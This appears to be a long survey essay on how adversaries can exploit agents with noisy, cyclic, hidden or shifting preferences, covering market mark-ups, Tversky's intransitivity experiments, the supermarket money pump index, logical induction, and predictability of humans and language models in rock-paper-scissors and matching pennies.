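Going from ten sellers to a thousand only halves the mark-up under Gaussian noise. A seller makes a sale only when the buyer rates its version highest, so its mark-up depends on its typical lead over the runner-up. With n sellers, this lead shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln n), because adding sellers pushes the highest rating further into the thin tail, where the next rating is still some distance away. The lead shrinks faster under uniform noise, which has a maximum, because the best few ratings crowd together just below it as sellers are added.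 With fatter tails, as in the lognormal distribution, the lead grows and additional sellers raise the price.

Perloff and Salop argued that cases of lasting market power are unrealistic because nobody can pay more than they own, which puts an upper limit on valuations. They proved that, with such a limit, the mark-up disappears as the number of sellers grows without bound. The proof is correct, but we can infer little from it about a market with ten or a hundred sellers. Gabaix and colleagues describe noise that has an upper limit, yet the mark-up falls only in proportion to 1/(ln n)², where n is the number of sellers.

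Mutual fund fees offer some support. Gabaix and colleagues point out that funds charge more than 1 per cent of assets in most asset classes, even where hundreds of them compete. But their model assumes identical sellers, and funds differ in service and reputation, so confusion isn't the only possible explanation for the fees.

Laboratory markets can rule out such differences. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024), a report for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes markets in which two sellers offered identical objects to two buyers. Each object cost a seller 100 tokens and was worth 800 to a buyer. Standard theory predicts a price of about 100. In some sessions each seller stated a single price, and in others they could split it into as many as 16 parts, which the buyers had to add up. Splitting the price raised buyers' error rate by more than 16 percentage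 points and average prices by more than 70 per cent.

In a second experiment, complexity raised prices by about 69 per cent with two sellers and by about 38 per cent with four. That proportional drop is close to the 45 per cent by which the mark-up from Gaussian noise falls between two sellers and four, but the match is probably luck, because the sellers in this experiment chose how confusing to be. Buyers made mistakes more often with four sellers (20.1 per cent of the time) than with two (9.9 per cent).

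An agent's noise may therefore not stay at its original level. Beckett found that when one seller set a low price, the other could often profit most by charging more and making the price harder to work out. In an earlier experiment by Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, sellers could add attributes that did nothing for the buyer, and products with more attributes led to worse choices and higher prices. Laibson and Gabaix (2004), in *Competition and Consumer Confusion*, even argue that competition makes sellers add more needless complexity. In the mug example, each extra dollar of s is worth 28 cents per offer to the adversary. (Fees that buyers overlook altogether work differently, since the buyer's error then always favours the seller.)

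Buyers can lose this money without anyone getting rich. In Perloff and Salop's model, new sellers enter until the mark-up just covers their fixed costs. Sellers then break even, and buyers who see imaginary differences pay for more factories and offices than they need. A lack of visibly successful exploiters is therefore poor evidence that an agent's errors are harmless.

### Mistaking noise for a cycle

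An adversary that does look for cycles will find them in random choices. If an agent tosses a coin between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A, two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. Five equally valuable goods form ten groups of three, so an adversary that observes one choice from each pair will see 2.5 cyclic groups on average.

Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help. If the adversary observes 21 choices from each pair and takes the majority as the agent's preference, the chance of an apparent cycle among three goods is still one in four, because the majority of an odd number of fair coin tosses is itself a fair coin toss. The majorities do become proportionally narrower, so an adversary should look at how lopsided the choices are as well as their direction.

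The best-known experiment on cyclic preferences had a subtler version of this problem. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered students five gambles. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 for gamble e. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose e over a because that difference in probability was too large to ignore.

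Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student picked a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, yet picked e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students had majority choices that formed a circle, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant. He argued that chance couldn't explain them, because random choices would produce circles in both directions and all of these ran in the direction he had predicted.

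That argument is convincing against coin tossing, but choices can vary in other ways. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week. The adviser always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. On any given day, her ranking of the places is consistent. Over many meetings, however, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time, so her preferences look cyclic.

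Any single ranking of A, B and C can satisfy at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. The frequencies of these three choices therefore can't add up to more than 2, however the rankings vary. The adviser's frequencies add up to exactly 2. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and C over A 30 per cent. His majority choices form a consistent order, A, B, C, but his frequencies add up to 2.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

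The same reasoning gives a limit of 4 for a circle of five gambles. The figures for Tversky's student add up to 4.10, which exceeds the limit by only about half a standard error, with 20 choices behind each figure. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits of this kind together and found that only one of the eight students broke them significantly. That student's figures for the same circle add up to 4.25. Tversky had selected the eight from a larger group because they seemed likely to choose inconsistently, so even this result could be a false alarm.

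They then ran their own version with 18 students, without selection. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 from every pair in three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, two broke the limits significantly, both from the same student. A 5 per cent test would produce two or three false alarms in that many. The test could detect violations, since it rejected about 77 per cent of simulated data sets drawn from choice patterns that no mixture of rankings can produce.

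This is good evidence that stable cycles are rarer than Tversky's result suggests, at least for gambles like these. But later analyses that also use how long people take to decide have found cyclic preferences that noise can't explain.

Passing such a test doesn't make an agent safe, either. The agent that tosses a coin between goods has frequencies that add up to 1.5, below the limit of 2, yet it still pays $0.50 for every offer to swap mugs. Whether an agent loses anything through variable choices depends on why they vary. If the adviser pays a dollar to meet somewhere closer, she gets a shorter walk, while the agent with the mug gets nothing for its money.

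An adversary that mistakes random choices for cyclic preferences can badly misjudge its profit. Suppose a candidate choosing at random happens to pick C over A, B over C and A over B, and Gustafsson's dean concludes that the candidate's preferences are cyclic. The dean makes his three offers once each at $1 per swap and expects to collect $3. The candidate accepts each offer with a probability of one half, so the dean collects $0.88 on average. But the candidate ends up with contract B one time in eight and contract C one time in four, and these cost the university $500 and $1,000 more than A. After counting the fees, the university loses about $312 on average.

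The dean could still get his $3 if the candidate let him repeat each refused offer, which would take six offers on average. He would do better to trade contracts that cost the university the same, because then it wouldn't matter where the candidate stopped. An adversary can also overlook an agent it could exploit. With three goods, a random agent shows no cycle three times out of four. An adversary that looks only for cycles will then leave the agent alone, even though the agent would pay for mug swaps just as often as one that shows a cycle.

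### When noise does protect

Some errors cost the agent little because they don't affect its choice between sellers. In lecture slides titled *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and therefore values one at $10 million. In a competitive market, they pay the same price as everyone else. If they believed that only one farm's apples would save them, and the farmer knew this, the farmer could charge $10 million. Similarly, in Perloff and Salop's model, an error that raises the buyer's valuation of every seller's version equally doesn't affect the mark-up. Someone who misjudges a whole category of goods may buy something they don't need, but lose at most its market price.

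An agent can also protect itself by setting the prices. If it charges $1 for any mug swap, it can decide at random whether to trade and never lose money by it. If its estimates of value are noisy, it also needs a margin, because an adversary with a good benchmark can trade against its errors in either direction, as Peter's friend did. Suppose its estimates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of $1, and it offers to buy at its estimate minus the margin and sell at its estimate plus the margin. An adversary that knows the true value earns an average of 80 cents per quote with no margin, 17 cents with a $1 margin and 1.7 cents with a $2 margin. Other customers may pay the margin without knowing the true value, and that income can more than cover the remaining loss, though a wide margin drives some of them away.

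Refusing any fee above a fixed limit helps if the limit is lower than the adversary's best fee. When s is $10, a limit of $1 reduces the adversary's income from $2.78 to about $0.48 per offer, and a limit of 10 cents reduces it to about 5 cents. But 10,000 offers at 5 cents each still cost the agent $500, so an agent that trades quickly also needs a limit on its total spending. The limit has to cover everything the agent gives up, or the adversary can charge no fee and offer a worse mug instead. The limit also makes the agent miss genuine improvements that cost more than the limit. The agent's protection here comes from the limit rather than the noise, and with the same limit and no noise it would lose nothing.

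Noise alone comes closest to protecting an agent when the errors balance out and the adversary can't choose which ones to accept, as with the friend who had committed to buying back Peter's bet. A supplier might be in the same position if its contract requires it to trade at whatever price the agent's software produces. A supplier that can refuse will trade only when the agent overpays.

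## Hidden inconsistencies: counting the cost of the search

An agent with a hidden cycle gives the same answers every time, so an adversary has to find the cycle only once. The adversary earns nothing until it does. The adversary with the blue mug, by contrast, collected fees from random acceptances without learning anything about the agent. The search is worth starting only if cycles are common enough, questions are cheap enough, and the agent is slow enough to stop trading once the pump begins.

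Suppose that the agent has a fixed preference between any two goods, and that a share c of all groups of three goods form a cycle. The adversary picks a group at random and asks three questions, one about each pair. On average it has to go through 1/c groups to find a cycle. If each question costs k, the average cost of the search is

3k/c.

If a coin toss permanently fixed each of the agent's preferences, c is again one quarter (two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic). At ten cents per question, finding a cycle then costs $1.20 on average. If only one group in a million is cyclic, the average cost rises to $300,000.

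Once the adversary has found the cycle, it collects a fee f on each of three swaps per lap. After L laps it has collected 3fL, which exceeds the cost of the search if fL is greater than k/c.

| Share of groups that are cyclic | Average cost of the search | Laps needed to recover it at $1 per swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | $1.20 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | $30 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $300,000 | 100,000 |

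An agent that can lose no more than $1,000 in total is therefore a bad target in the last two rows, even if it would never notice the cycle. In the first two rows, the adversary would still keep most of the $1,000.

### Shortcuts and clues

The adversary can skip the question about A and C if the agent prefers both to B, or B to both, because neither answer could then complete a cycle. An agent that is consistent nearly everywhere answers in one of these two ways two times in three, so a group takes 2⅓ questions on average, and the cost of the most expensive search in the table falls to about $233,000.

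Reusing answers seems to save much more. The 182 goods form 988,260 groups of three but only 16,471 pairs, so the adversary could check nearly a million groups for about $1,650. If one group in a million is cyclic, the adversary should find about one cycle on average.

But cycles come in clusters. Suppose that the agent ranks all its goods consistently, except that each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of being reversed. The share of cyclic groups is then also about one in a million. A single reversed pair among 182 goods creates about 60 cyclic groups on average, one for each good ranked between the two. The adversary therefore finds dozens of cycles about 1.6 per cent of the time and usually finds nothing. Every cycle contains at least one reversed pair, so whatever order the adversary asks its questions in, the search takes at least a million of them on average and costs at least $100,000.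 For errors scattered like this, 3k/c is at most three times too high.

A clue about where the errors lie can save the adversary far more money than clever bookkeeping. Tversky had such a clue when he designed gambles that he expected to produce cycles. If a theory like his picks out a set of groups in which one in a thousand is cyclic, the search costs $300 instead of $300,000. The adversary can also spread the cost over every agent that has the same cycle. With 10,000 identical agents, a $300,000 search costs $30 per agent.

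Someone who wants to show by sampling that an agent has few cycles pays more than the adversary. After N groups without a cycle, they can be 95 per cent confident only that c is below about 3/N. To show that c is below one in a million, they need to test three million groups, which costs $900,000 at ten cents per question. Even then, cycles could be common in a small set of groups that a clue could help the adversary find.

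### Cycles in shopping records

Sometimes the adversary doesn't have to ask anything, because the agent has left a record of its choices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which could be butter and eggs.

| | Price of butter | Price of eggs | What the household buys | What it pays | Cost of the other month's basket |
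|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 butter, 2 eggs | $5 | $4 |
| Month 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 butter, 1 eggs | $5 | $4 |

Each month the household chose the basket that cost a dollar more, and its choices form a cycle of two. A trader with some stock could sell the household the basket it wants at the shop's prices and restock each month with the cheaper one. After two months the trader would have its original stock plus $2 of the household's $10.

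Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by what the household spent in the months involved and call the result the money pump index. In the example it is 20 per cent. They grouped two years of checkout records from four American supermarkets into 26 four-week periods and calculated the index for 494 households. They found cycles in the food purchases of 396 households, with an average index of about 6 per cent. For a household that spends the average of $213 a month on food, that comes to $12.80.

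A trader couldn't take $12.80 every month, though, because the median household had only two or three cycles in two years. Two cycles of two months each cover at most four months, and 6 per cent of average spending over four months is about $51. The household spent roughly $5,500 on food over the two years.

Even $51 may be too high. The records contain shelf prices, and some shoppers paid less because they used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the cycles, and they couldn't reject that explanation for any of them. Their test is conservative about finding irrationality, but they could reject the explanation for about 5 per cent of the cycles only by assuming errors a fifth as large. They describe their trader as fictional and take no position on whether real traders would try this.

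A supermarket could search for cycles almost for free because it already has the records. Each household's 26 periods form 325 pairs, of which about three were cycles on average. All but one of the 396 households had at least one two-period cycle. Echenique and colleagues also found more severe cycles in older, poorer, less educated and smaller households, so a trader would know where to look first. In this case, the household is protected because a trader could take so little from it.

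### Counting every cycle and finding the best one

Cycles can also be longer than two periods, and 26 periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ of them. Echenique and colleagues wanted each household's average over all its cycles, but the full calculation was too large, so they had to stop at cycles of four periods.

*Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (Smeulders, 2015) presents joint work showing that computing the mean or median index is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method would imply that NP is the same as P, the class of problems that are quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

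The proof for the mean starts with any network whose cycles someone wants to count. Smeulders builds a shopping record that has the same cycles plus one extra cycle of known severity. Making only the extra cycle more severe, by a known amount, raises the mean index by that amount divided by the number of cycles, so computing the mean before and after the change is enough to find the number. A fast way to compute the mean would therefore be a fast way to count cycles, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved to be #P-complete in 1979.

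An adversary needs only one good cycle, not the mean, and Smeulders shows that the cycle with the highest index, measured as a share of spending, is easy to find. One standard method starts by guessing a share, say 10 per cent. It scores each step from one period to another as the money gained on that step minus 10 per cent of the spending in that period. Some cycle has an index above 10 per cent exactly when some cycle has a positive total score, and a computer can test for that without listing the cycles. With 26 periods, the test takes on the order of 26³, or 17,576, basic steps. Ten guesses, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the highest index to within a tenth of a percentage point.

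Smeulders's search took only a few seconds for all 494 households. In households with cycles, the most severe cycle in each averaged about 9.4 per cent of spending, and the highest was 40 per cent.

The cycle with the highest percentage may not earn the most dollars. Finding the single cycle with the largest total in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but the problem becomes easier if the trader can run several cycles at once. Lanier and colleagues consider all the ways of reassigning the household's baskets to different months so that the trader still buys each basket once but pays less overall. The best reassignment earns at least as much as any single cycle, and linear programming can calculate that amount quickly. The difficulty of counting cycles therefore doesn't protect the household.

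So far the trader has had the complete record, which it would only have after the last month. Lanier and colleagues prove that it can do equally well without that record in the long run if prices and purchases vary at random, with probabilities that stay the same over time. A trader that knows how often each set of prices occurs and how often the household buys each basket, but not which basket goes with which prices, can then earn as much per month as one that foresees everything.

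Suppose each month's butter and egg prices are equally likely to be those of month 1 or month 2. The trader sells the household whatever it asks for and restocks with whichever basket is cheaper. It makes $1 a month without forecasting any prices or purchases. If the household bought the cheaper basket instead, the trader would sell it for $4 and replace it for $4, breaking even. But the trader needs storage, because after 100 months it will typically have about ten packs too many of one good and ten too few of the other.

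This total also includes money that has nothing to do with incoherence. Someone who buys three cans of fuel at $2 each in the month they get paid, and one can at $1 the next month, could have saved $2 by buying one can in the first month and three in the second. Their preferences may still be consistent, because they may have had little money left in the second month.

### Beliefs that are hard to check

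It can be hard even to tell whether an agent's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to statements built from n basic claims, each either true or false. There are 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsehood. The agent is coherent if some set of non-negative weights on these combinations, adding up to 1, reproduces all its probabilities. The number of combinations grows from eight with three claims to more than 10¹⁵ with 50.

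*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) equates checking whether an agent's probabilities are coherent with probabilistic satisfiability, which is NP-complete. This means that it belongs to NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything else in NP. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains why it is so hard. If the agent's probabilities are all 1, checking them means finding out whether all the statements can be true together, which is already an NP-complete problem.

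These results are about the hardest cases, but an adversary will look for easy ones first. The book on rain and no rain needed only one claim and its opposite. An agent with opinions about 1,000 claims has about 166 million groups of three, and a computer can quickly check each group against its eight combinations of true and false. The difficulty of the search protects an agent only if its beliefs are consistent within every small group but inconsistent as a whole. For instance, someone might be certain that a school timetable will meet each of 300 requirements when no timetable could meet them all.

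Other inconsistencies stay hidden because they depend on facts that nobody knows. Some versions of the probability axioms require certainty about every logical truth, or even every necessary truth, but no general procedure exists for recognising such truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kennedy and Chihara with pointing out in 1979 that a bookie's ignorance of such a truth may protect even agents that must post prices and accept every bet from exploitation.

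The 10^1,000,000th decimal digit of π is mathematically determined, so the strictest version of the axioms allows only a probability of 1 or 0 for the claim that it is a 7. An agent that prices a $1 ticket on that claim at ten cents is therefore incoherent. An adversary could make a sure profit by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7 and selling it if it isn't, but it has no way to find out whether the digit is a 7.

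Every real agent has inconsistencies like this one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that nobody should expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because obeying those laws itself takes computation.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. The paper treats the reasoner's beliefs as a market. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement, and it must buy and sell tickets at that price. A ticket pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process publishes a growing list of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing this process as a community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked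 proofs.

The adversary is a trader, meaning a rule that decides each day which tickets to buy and sell. Like Peter's friend, it sees the prices before it trades. It must be efficiently computable, which means the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price on a statement that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" by buying when the price is below 50 cents and selling when it isn't. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

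Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on each day under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss doesn't qualify, because the possible losses have no limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. This trader exploits the market because, if the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then and makes 50 cents a day from then on.

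A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves or disproves. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true. A ticket on each statement is worth $1 if that statement is true, and the two tickets cost 20 cents and 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5 and are together worth at least $10. Arbitrageurs look for similar gaps in real prediction markets.

Suppose a market prices some statement and its negation at 60 cents each for 100 days, and nothing is wrong with its prices after that. A trader that sells one ticket of each kind every day makes 20 cents a day at no risk. The prices are incoherent during those 100 days, but the trader's gains end at $20, so in this sense the trader does not exploit the market.

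Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such process of publishing theorems, there is a computable way to set prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. They call a market with this property a logical inductor. Their algorithm works through the list of efficient traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one large trading firm. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices.

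An adversary could read every line of the algorithm, but simulating all those traders takes far more computing time than any one of them has. The market is safe in the long run because it adjusts to every pattern that an efficient trader could use against it.

Many kinds of incoherence fade because a trader could exploit them if they persisted. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high without predicting when the next swing would come. Similarly, if a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of tickets on the three possible outputs should add up to $1 for each input. If they kept adding up to $1.05, a trader could sell all three tickets each time, wait for the program to finish and keep five cents. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach a total of $1 well before anyone has run the program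 on the input in question, though the individual prices may still be wrong.

### Digits that nobody can predict

For some questions, the trader has no pattern to find. One example is a sequence of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, where each digit is too far out for anyone to calculate in time. About one in ten of the claims should be true. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subsequence with a different share of true claims. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for a pseudorandom sequence approach the overall share of true claims, which here would be ten cents on the dollar.

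Each of these prices is wrong, since every ticket is worth either $1 or nothing. A trader that knew all the digits would make 90 cents by buying the ticket on each true claim and 10 cents by selling the ticket on each false one, for an average of 18 cents per ticket. An efficient trader that buys tickets only breaks even on average, because it pays 10 cents for each ticket and one in ten pays out, whatever rule it uses to choose them.

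But the digits' unpredictability protects the agent only if its price is right on average. If it paid 30 cents per ticket, a trader that knew nothing about any particular digit could sell it every ticket and make an average of 20 cents on each. Peter's friend profited from the same kind of error without predicting the die.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a good reasoner can have a terrible record. They imagine larger and larger clusters of claims, where the claims in each cluster are all true or all false depending on one distant digit of π. A good reasoner charges about 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given claim is true. If a cluster of a billion claims turns out to be true, a billion tickets in a row pay out, yet no efficient trader could have known which way to bet. Anyone judging an agent by its past losses should therefore ask whether an adversary could have predicted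 them.

### What the theorem leaves open

These guarantees are of little use to someone who plans to run an agent for five years, because they concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices can be wrong in any way for any finite number of days. In the example with 100 bad days, a trader that sold a million tickets of each kind every day would make $20 million, and its gains would still count as limited.

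Restricting the traders' computing time doesn't help over a finite period either. A trader that starts with a list of the correct answers for the first million days is still efficiently computable, because looking up an answer takes little time. It remains a threat until the list runs out.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. The market could be protected against a different class of traders, but an adversary with more computing power than that class allows might still know some of the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.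 The theory therefore can't be used to predict when a particular agent will become safe.

Logical inductors also only set prices, while an agent with cyclic preferences has to choose between options. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for agents that make decisions with limited computing power. Roughly, the agent must test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and follow the ones that predict high rewards and deliver them.

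Suppose an agent like this meets Gustafsson's dean every morning and starts each day with contract A. Its reward is the value of the contract it has at the end of the day, minus the fees. One hypothesis is to refuse every offer, with the promise that the agent will still have contract A and all its money, and this promise holds every day. Another is to accept all three offers, which leaves the agent with the same contract and $3 less. The agent should come to prefer refusing, even if no one, including the agent, ever works out that its preferences were cyclic.

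Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they interact. In game theory, folk theorems typically show that repeated play can settle into many outcomes, some much better for one player than for another. Meeting this standard of rationality therefore probably doesn't guarantee an agent good terms from a trader that is also learning.

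The agent also has to keep testing bad hypotheses, so it will never completely stop making losing trades, though they can become increasingly rare. The standard also doesn't limit how many laps the agent may pay for before it learns to refuse. An adversary that spent $30 on finding the cycle needs only ten laps to recover the money.

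## Shifting preferences: comparing the speed of change with the speed of learning

An agent whose preferences keep changing may escape exploitation if they change before an adversary's profits from a cycle cover the cost of finding it. Faster change does not always make the agent safer, because the adversary can also study how the preferences change, and some fast changes are very easy to follow.

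### Betting on the next direction

Suppose an agent posts a price for a ticket every round, and the price is always wrong by δ, either too high or too low. After each round, the direction of the error reverses with probability h. The adversary has a sound benchmark but must commit to buying or selling before it sees the price. It gains δ if it guesses the direction correctly and loses δ if it doesn't.

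The adversary's simplest guess is the direction it saw last. This guess is right with probability 1 − h, so it earns (1 − 2h)δ per round on average. If h is more than one half, this is a loss, so the adversary bets on the opposite direction and earns (2h − 1)δ. With the better of the two bets, it earns |1 − 2h|δ. The table gives the results for an error of ten cents.

| Chance of reversal (h) | Best bet | Average profit per round | Rounds needed to be about 98% sure of being ahead |
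|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same direction | 10 cents | 1 |
| 0.1 | same direction | 8 cents | 5 |
| 0.4 | same direction | 2 cents | 100 |
| 0.49 | same direction | 0.2 cents | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 | never |
| 0.9 | opposite direction | 8 cents | 5 |
| 1 | opposite direction | 10 cents | 1 |

An agent that reverses its preferences every round loses as much as one that never changes them. An agent is fully protected only if h, its probability of reversing in each round, is exactly 1/2, though an agent with h close to 1/2 is safe from any adversary that can't continue for thousands of rounds.

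Even an average h of one half doesn't prevent exploitation. Suppose the price alternates between two rounds too high and two rounds too low. The direction of the error reverses after half of all rounds, so an adversary that bets on the last direction breaks even, but one that recognizes the two-round pattern is always right. If the adversary can see the price before it trades, it earns δ every round whatever h is, as Peter's friend did.

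### When each change has to be learned afresh

Preferences can also change into something the adversary hasn't seen before. Suppose each set of preferences lasts m days. The adversary spends the first k days looking for a cycle, at a cost of c per day, and then earns g per day until the next change. Its average profit per day is

[(m − k)g − kc]/m,

which is positive if m is greater than k(1 + c/g). If the search takes 12 days at $1 a day and the cycle then earns $3 a day, an agent that changes every 30 days is worth $1.40 a day to the adversary. An agent that changes every 16 days is worth nothing.

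In this case speed does protect the agent, but irregular timing makes it less safe. Suppose the agent has a one in 16 chance of changing each day, so that its preferences still last 16 days on average. Some sets now last for months, and the adversary's gains on these more than cover its wasted searches. If it notices each change at once, it makes about 84 cents a day. (If it doesn't notice, it will trade on preferences the agent no longer has, which can cost more than the search.)

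Old preferences may also return. In Bales's example of a democracy whose governments disagree, a foreign power has to study each party only once if the same parties keep returning to office.

How long the search takes depends on the adversary. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Both the people and the models played 300-round games against bots with habits, such as usually playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 approached the best possible win rate sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar level. Neither the people nor the models did much better than chance against the most complex bot. A language model may therefore be able to exploit an agent that changes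 its habits just fast enough to stop a human trader from doing so.

### How well people manage to be unpredictable

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, so a machine can win consistently only if people's choices follow patterns.

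*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, a counter recorded whether repeating or changing would have been the better move. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, which limited the weight of old evidence and let the machine adapt to a player whose habits changed. If the machine had lost the last two times it was in a situation, it chose at random the next time that situation arose.

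Shannon's machine was simpler and used about half as many relays. It remembered only what its opponent had done on the last two occasions in each of eight situations. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine bet that it would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. The machine used 16 bits of memory and beat everyone who played it, according to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone.

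When the engineers connected the two machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software. Hagelbarger's machine led three of ten matches after 50 plays but lost all ten after 200, by an average of 113 to 87. A newer program that searched the whole history for repeated patterns then beat Shannon's machine by an average of 114 to 86. Even a machine that chooses at random whenever it finds no pattern can be predictable to an opponent with a longer memory.

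Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program. The program had five or ten predictors, one using the player's last move, another the last two, another the last three and so on. Each round it used whichever predictor had done best in the last five or ten rounds. It beat more than 95 per cent of the students. On average it finished about 37 wins ahead, and it beat one student by 198 wins to 47, with 55 draws. Against a player who chose at random, it would finish ahead or behind by no more than about 28 wins in 95 per cent of matches.

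The researchers also scored each predictor separately for the 11 students who faced ten of them. The predictor that always used the last four moves would have finished 48 wins ahead on average, compared with 36 for the program that kept switching predictors. Eleven players are too few for a firm conclusion, and they might have reacted differently to another opponent, but their habits don't seem to have shifted fast enough to make switching worthwhile.

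Other results suggest that people are harder to predict. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, players facing opponents they couldn't exploit played close to randomly as a group, and about as many individuals were unbiased as biased. But the experiment tested only for favourite moves and for reactions to wins, losses and draws, and a predictor that remembers four moves can detect other patterns.

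Language models have trouble with the same task. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the models chose each letter about half the time, but switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. In the direction model above, this is an h of 0.8 to 0.99, and an adversary would earn 60 to 98 per cent of what it could make with perfect foresight. All 48 sequences from one model, Gemma 4, contained exactly five of each letter, while ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

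### Changing after a loss

Someone who has just lost may suspect that their opponent predicted their choice, and change it to protect themselves. The opponent can anticipate this because it also knows who lost. Suppose a player of matching pennies always changes after a loss and repeats after a win. While they win half their rounds, they change half the time, so an adversary that looks only at their choices measures an h of one half and earns nothing. An adversary that also looks at the results can predict every choice. Once it does, the player loses every round and therefore changes every round.

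Even a player with a weaker habit, who changes after 70 per cent of losses and repeats after 70 per cent of wins, lets the adversary earn 40 per cent of what it could earn with perfect foresight.

*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* notes that earlier experiments, including *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, reliably found that people change their move after bad results. This habit seems hard to change. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Forder and colleagues found that adjusting the reward affected how often people repeated a winning move but not how often they abandoned a losing one.

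*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that language models trained to be helpful assistants tended to be more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, so losses don't always make an agent easier to predict. An adversary could exploit predictability after wins too, by letting such a model win when little is at stake.

### Selling to a buyer that learns

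Software often responds to gains and losses by a fixed rule. Many such rules are designed to have no regret. Regret is how much more the software would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout, and a no-regret algorithm keeps it negligible per round in the long run, whatever its opponents do. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most advertisers bidding on Bing behave roughly like no-regret learners.

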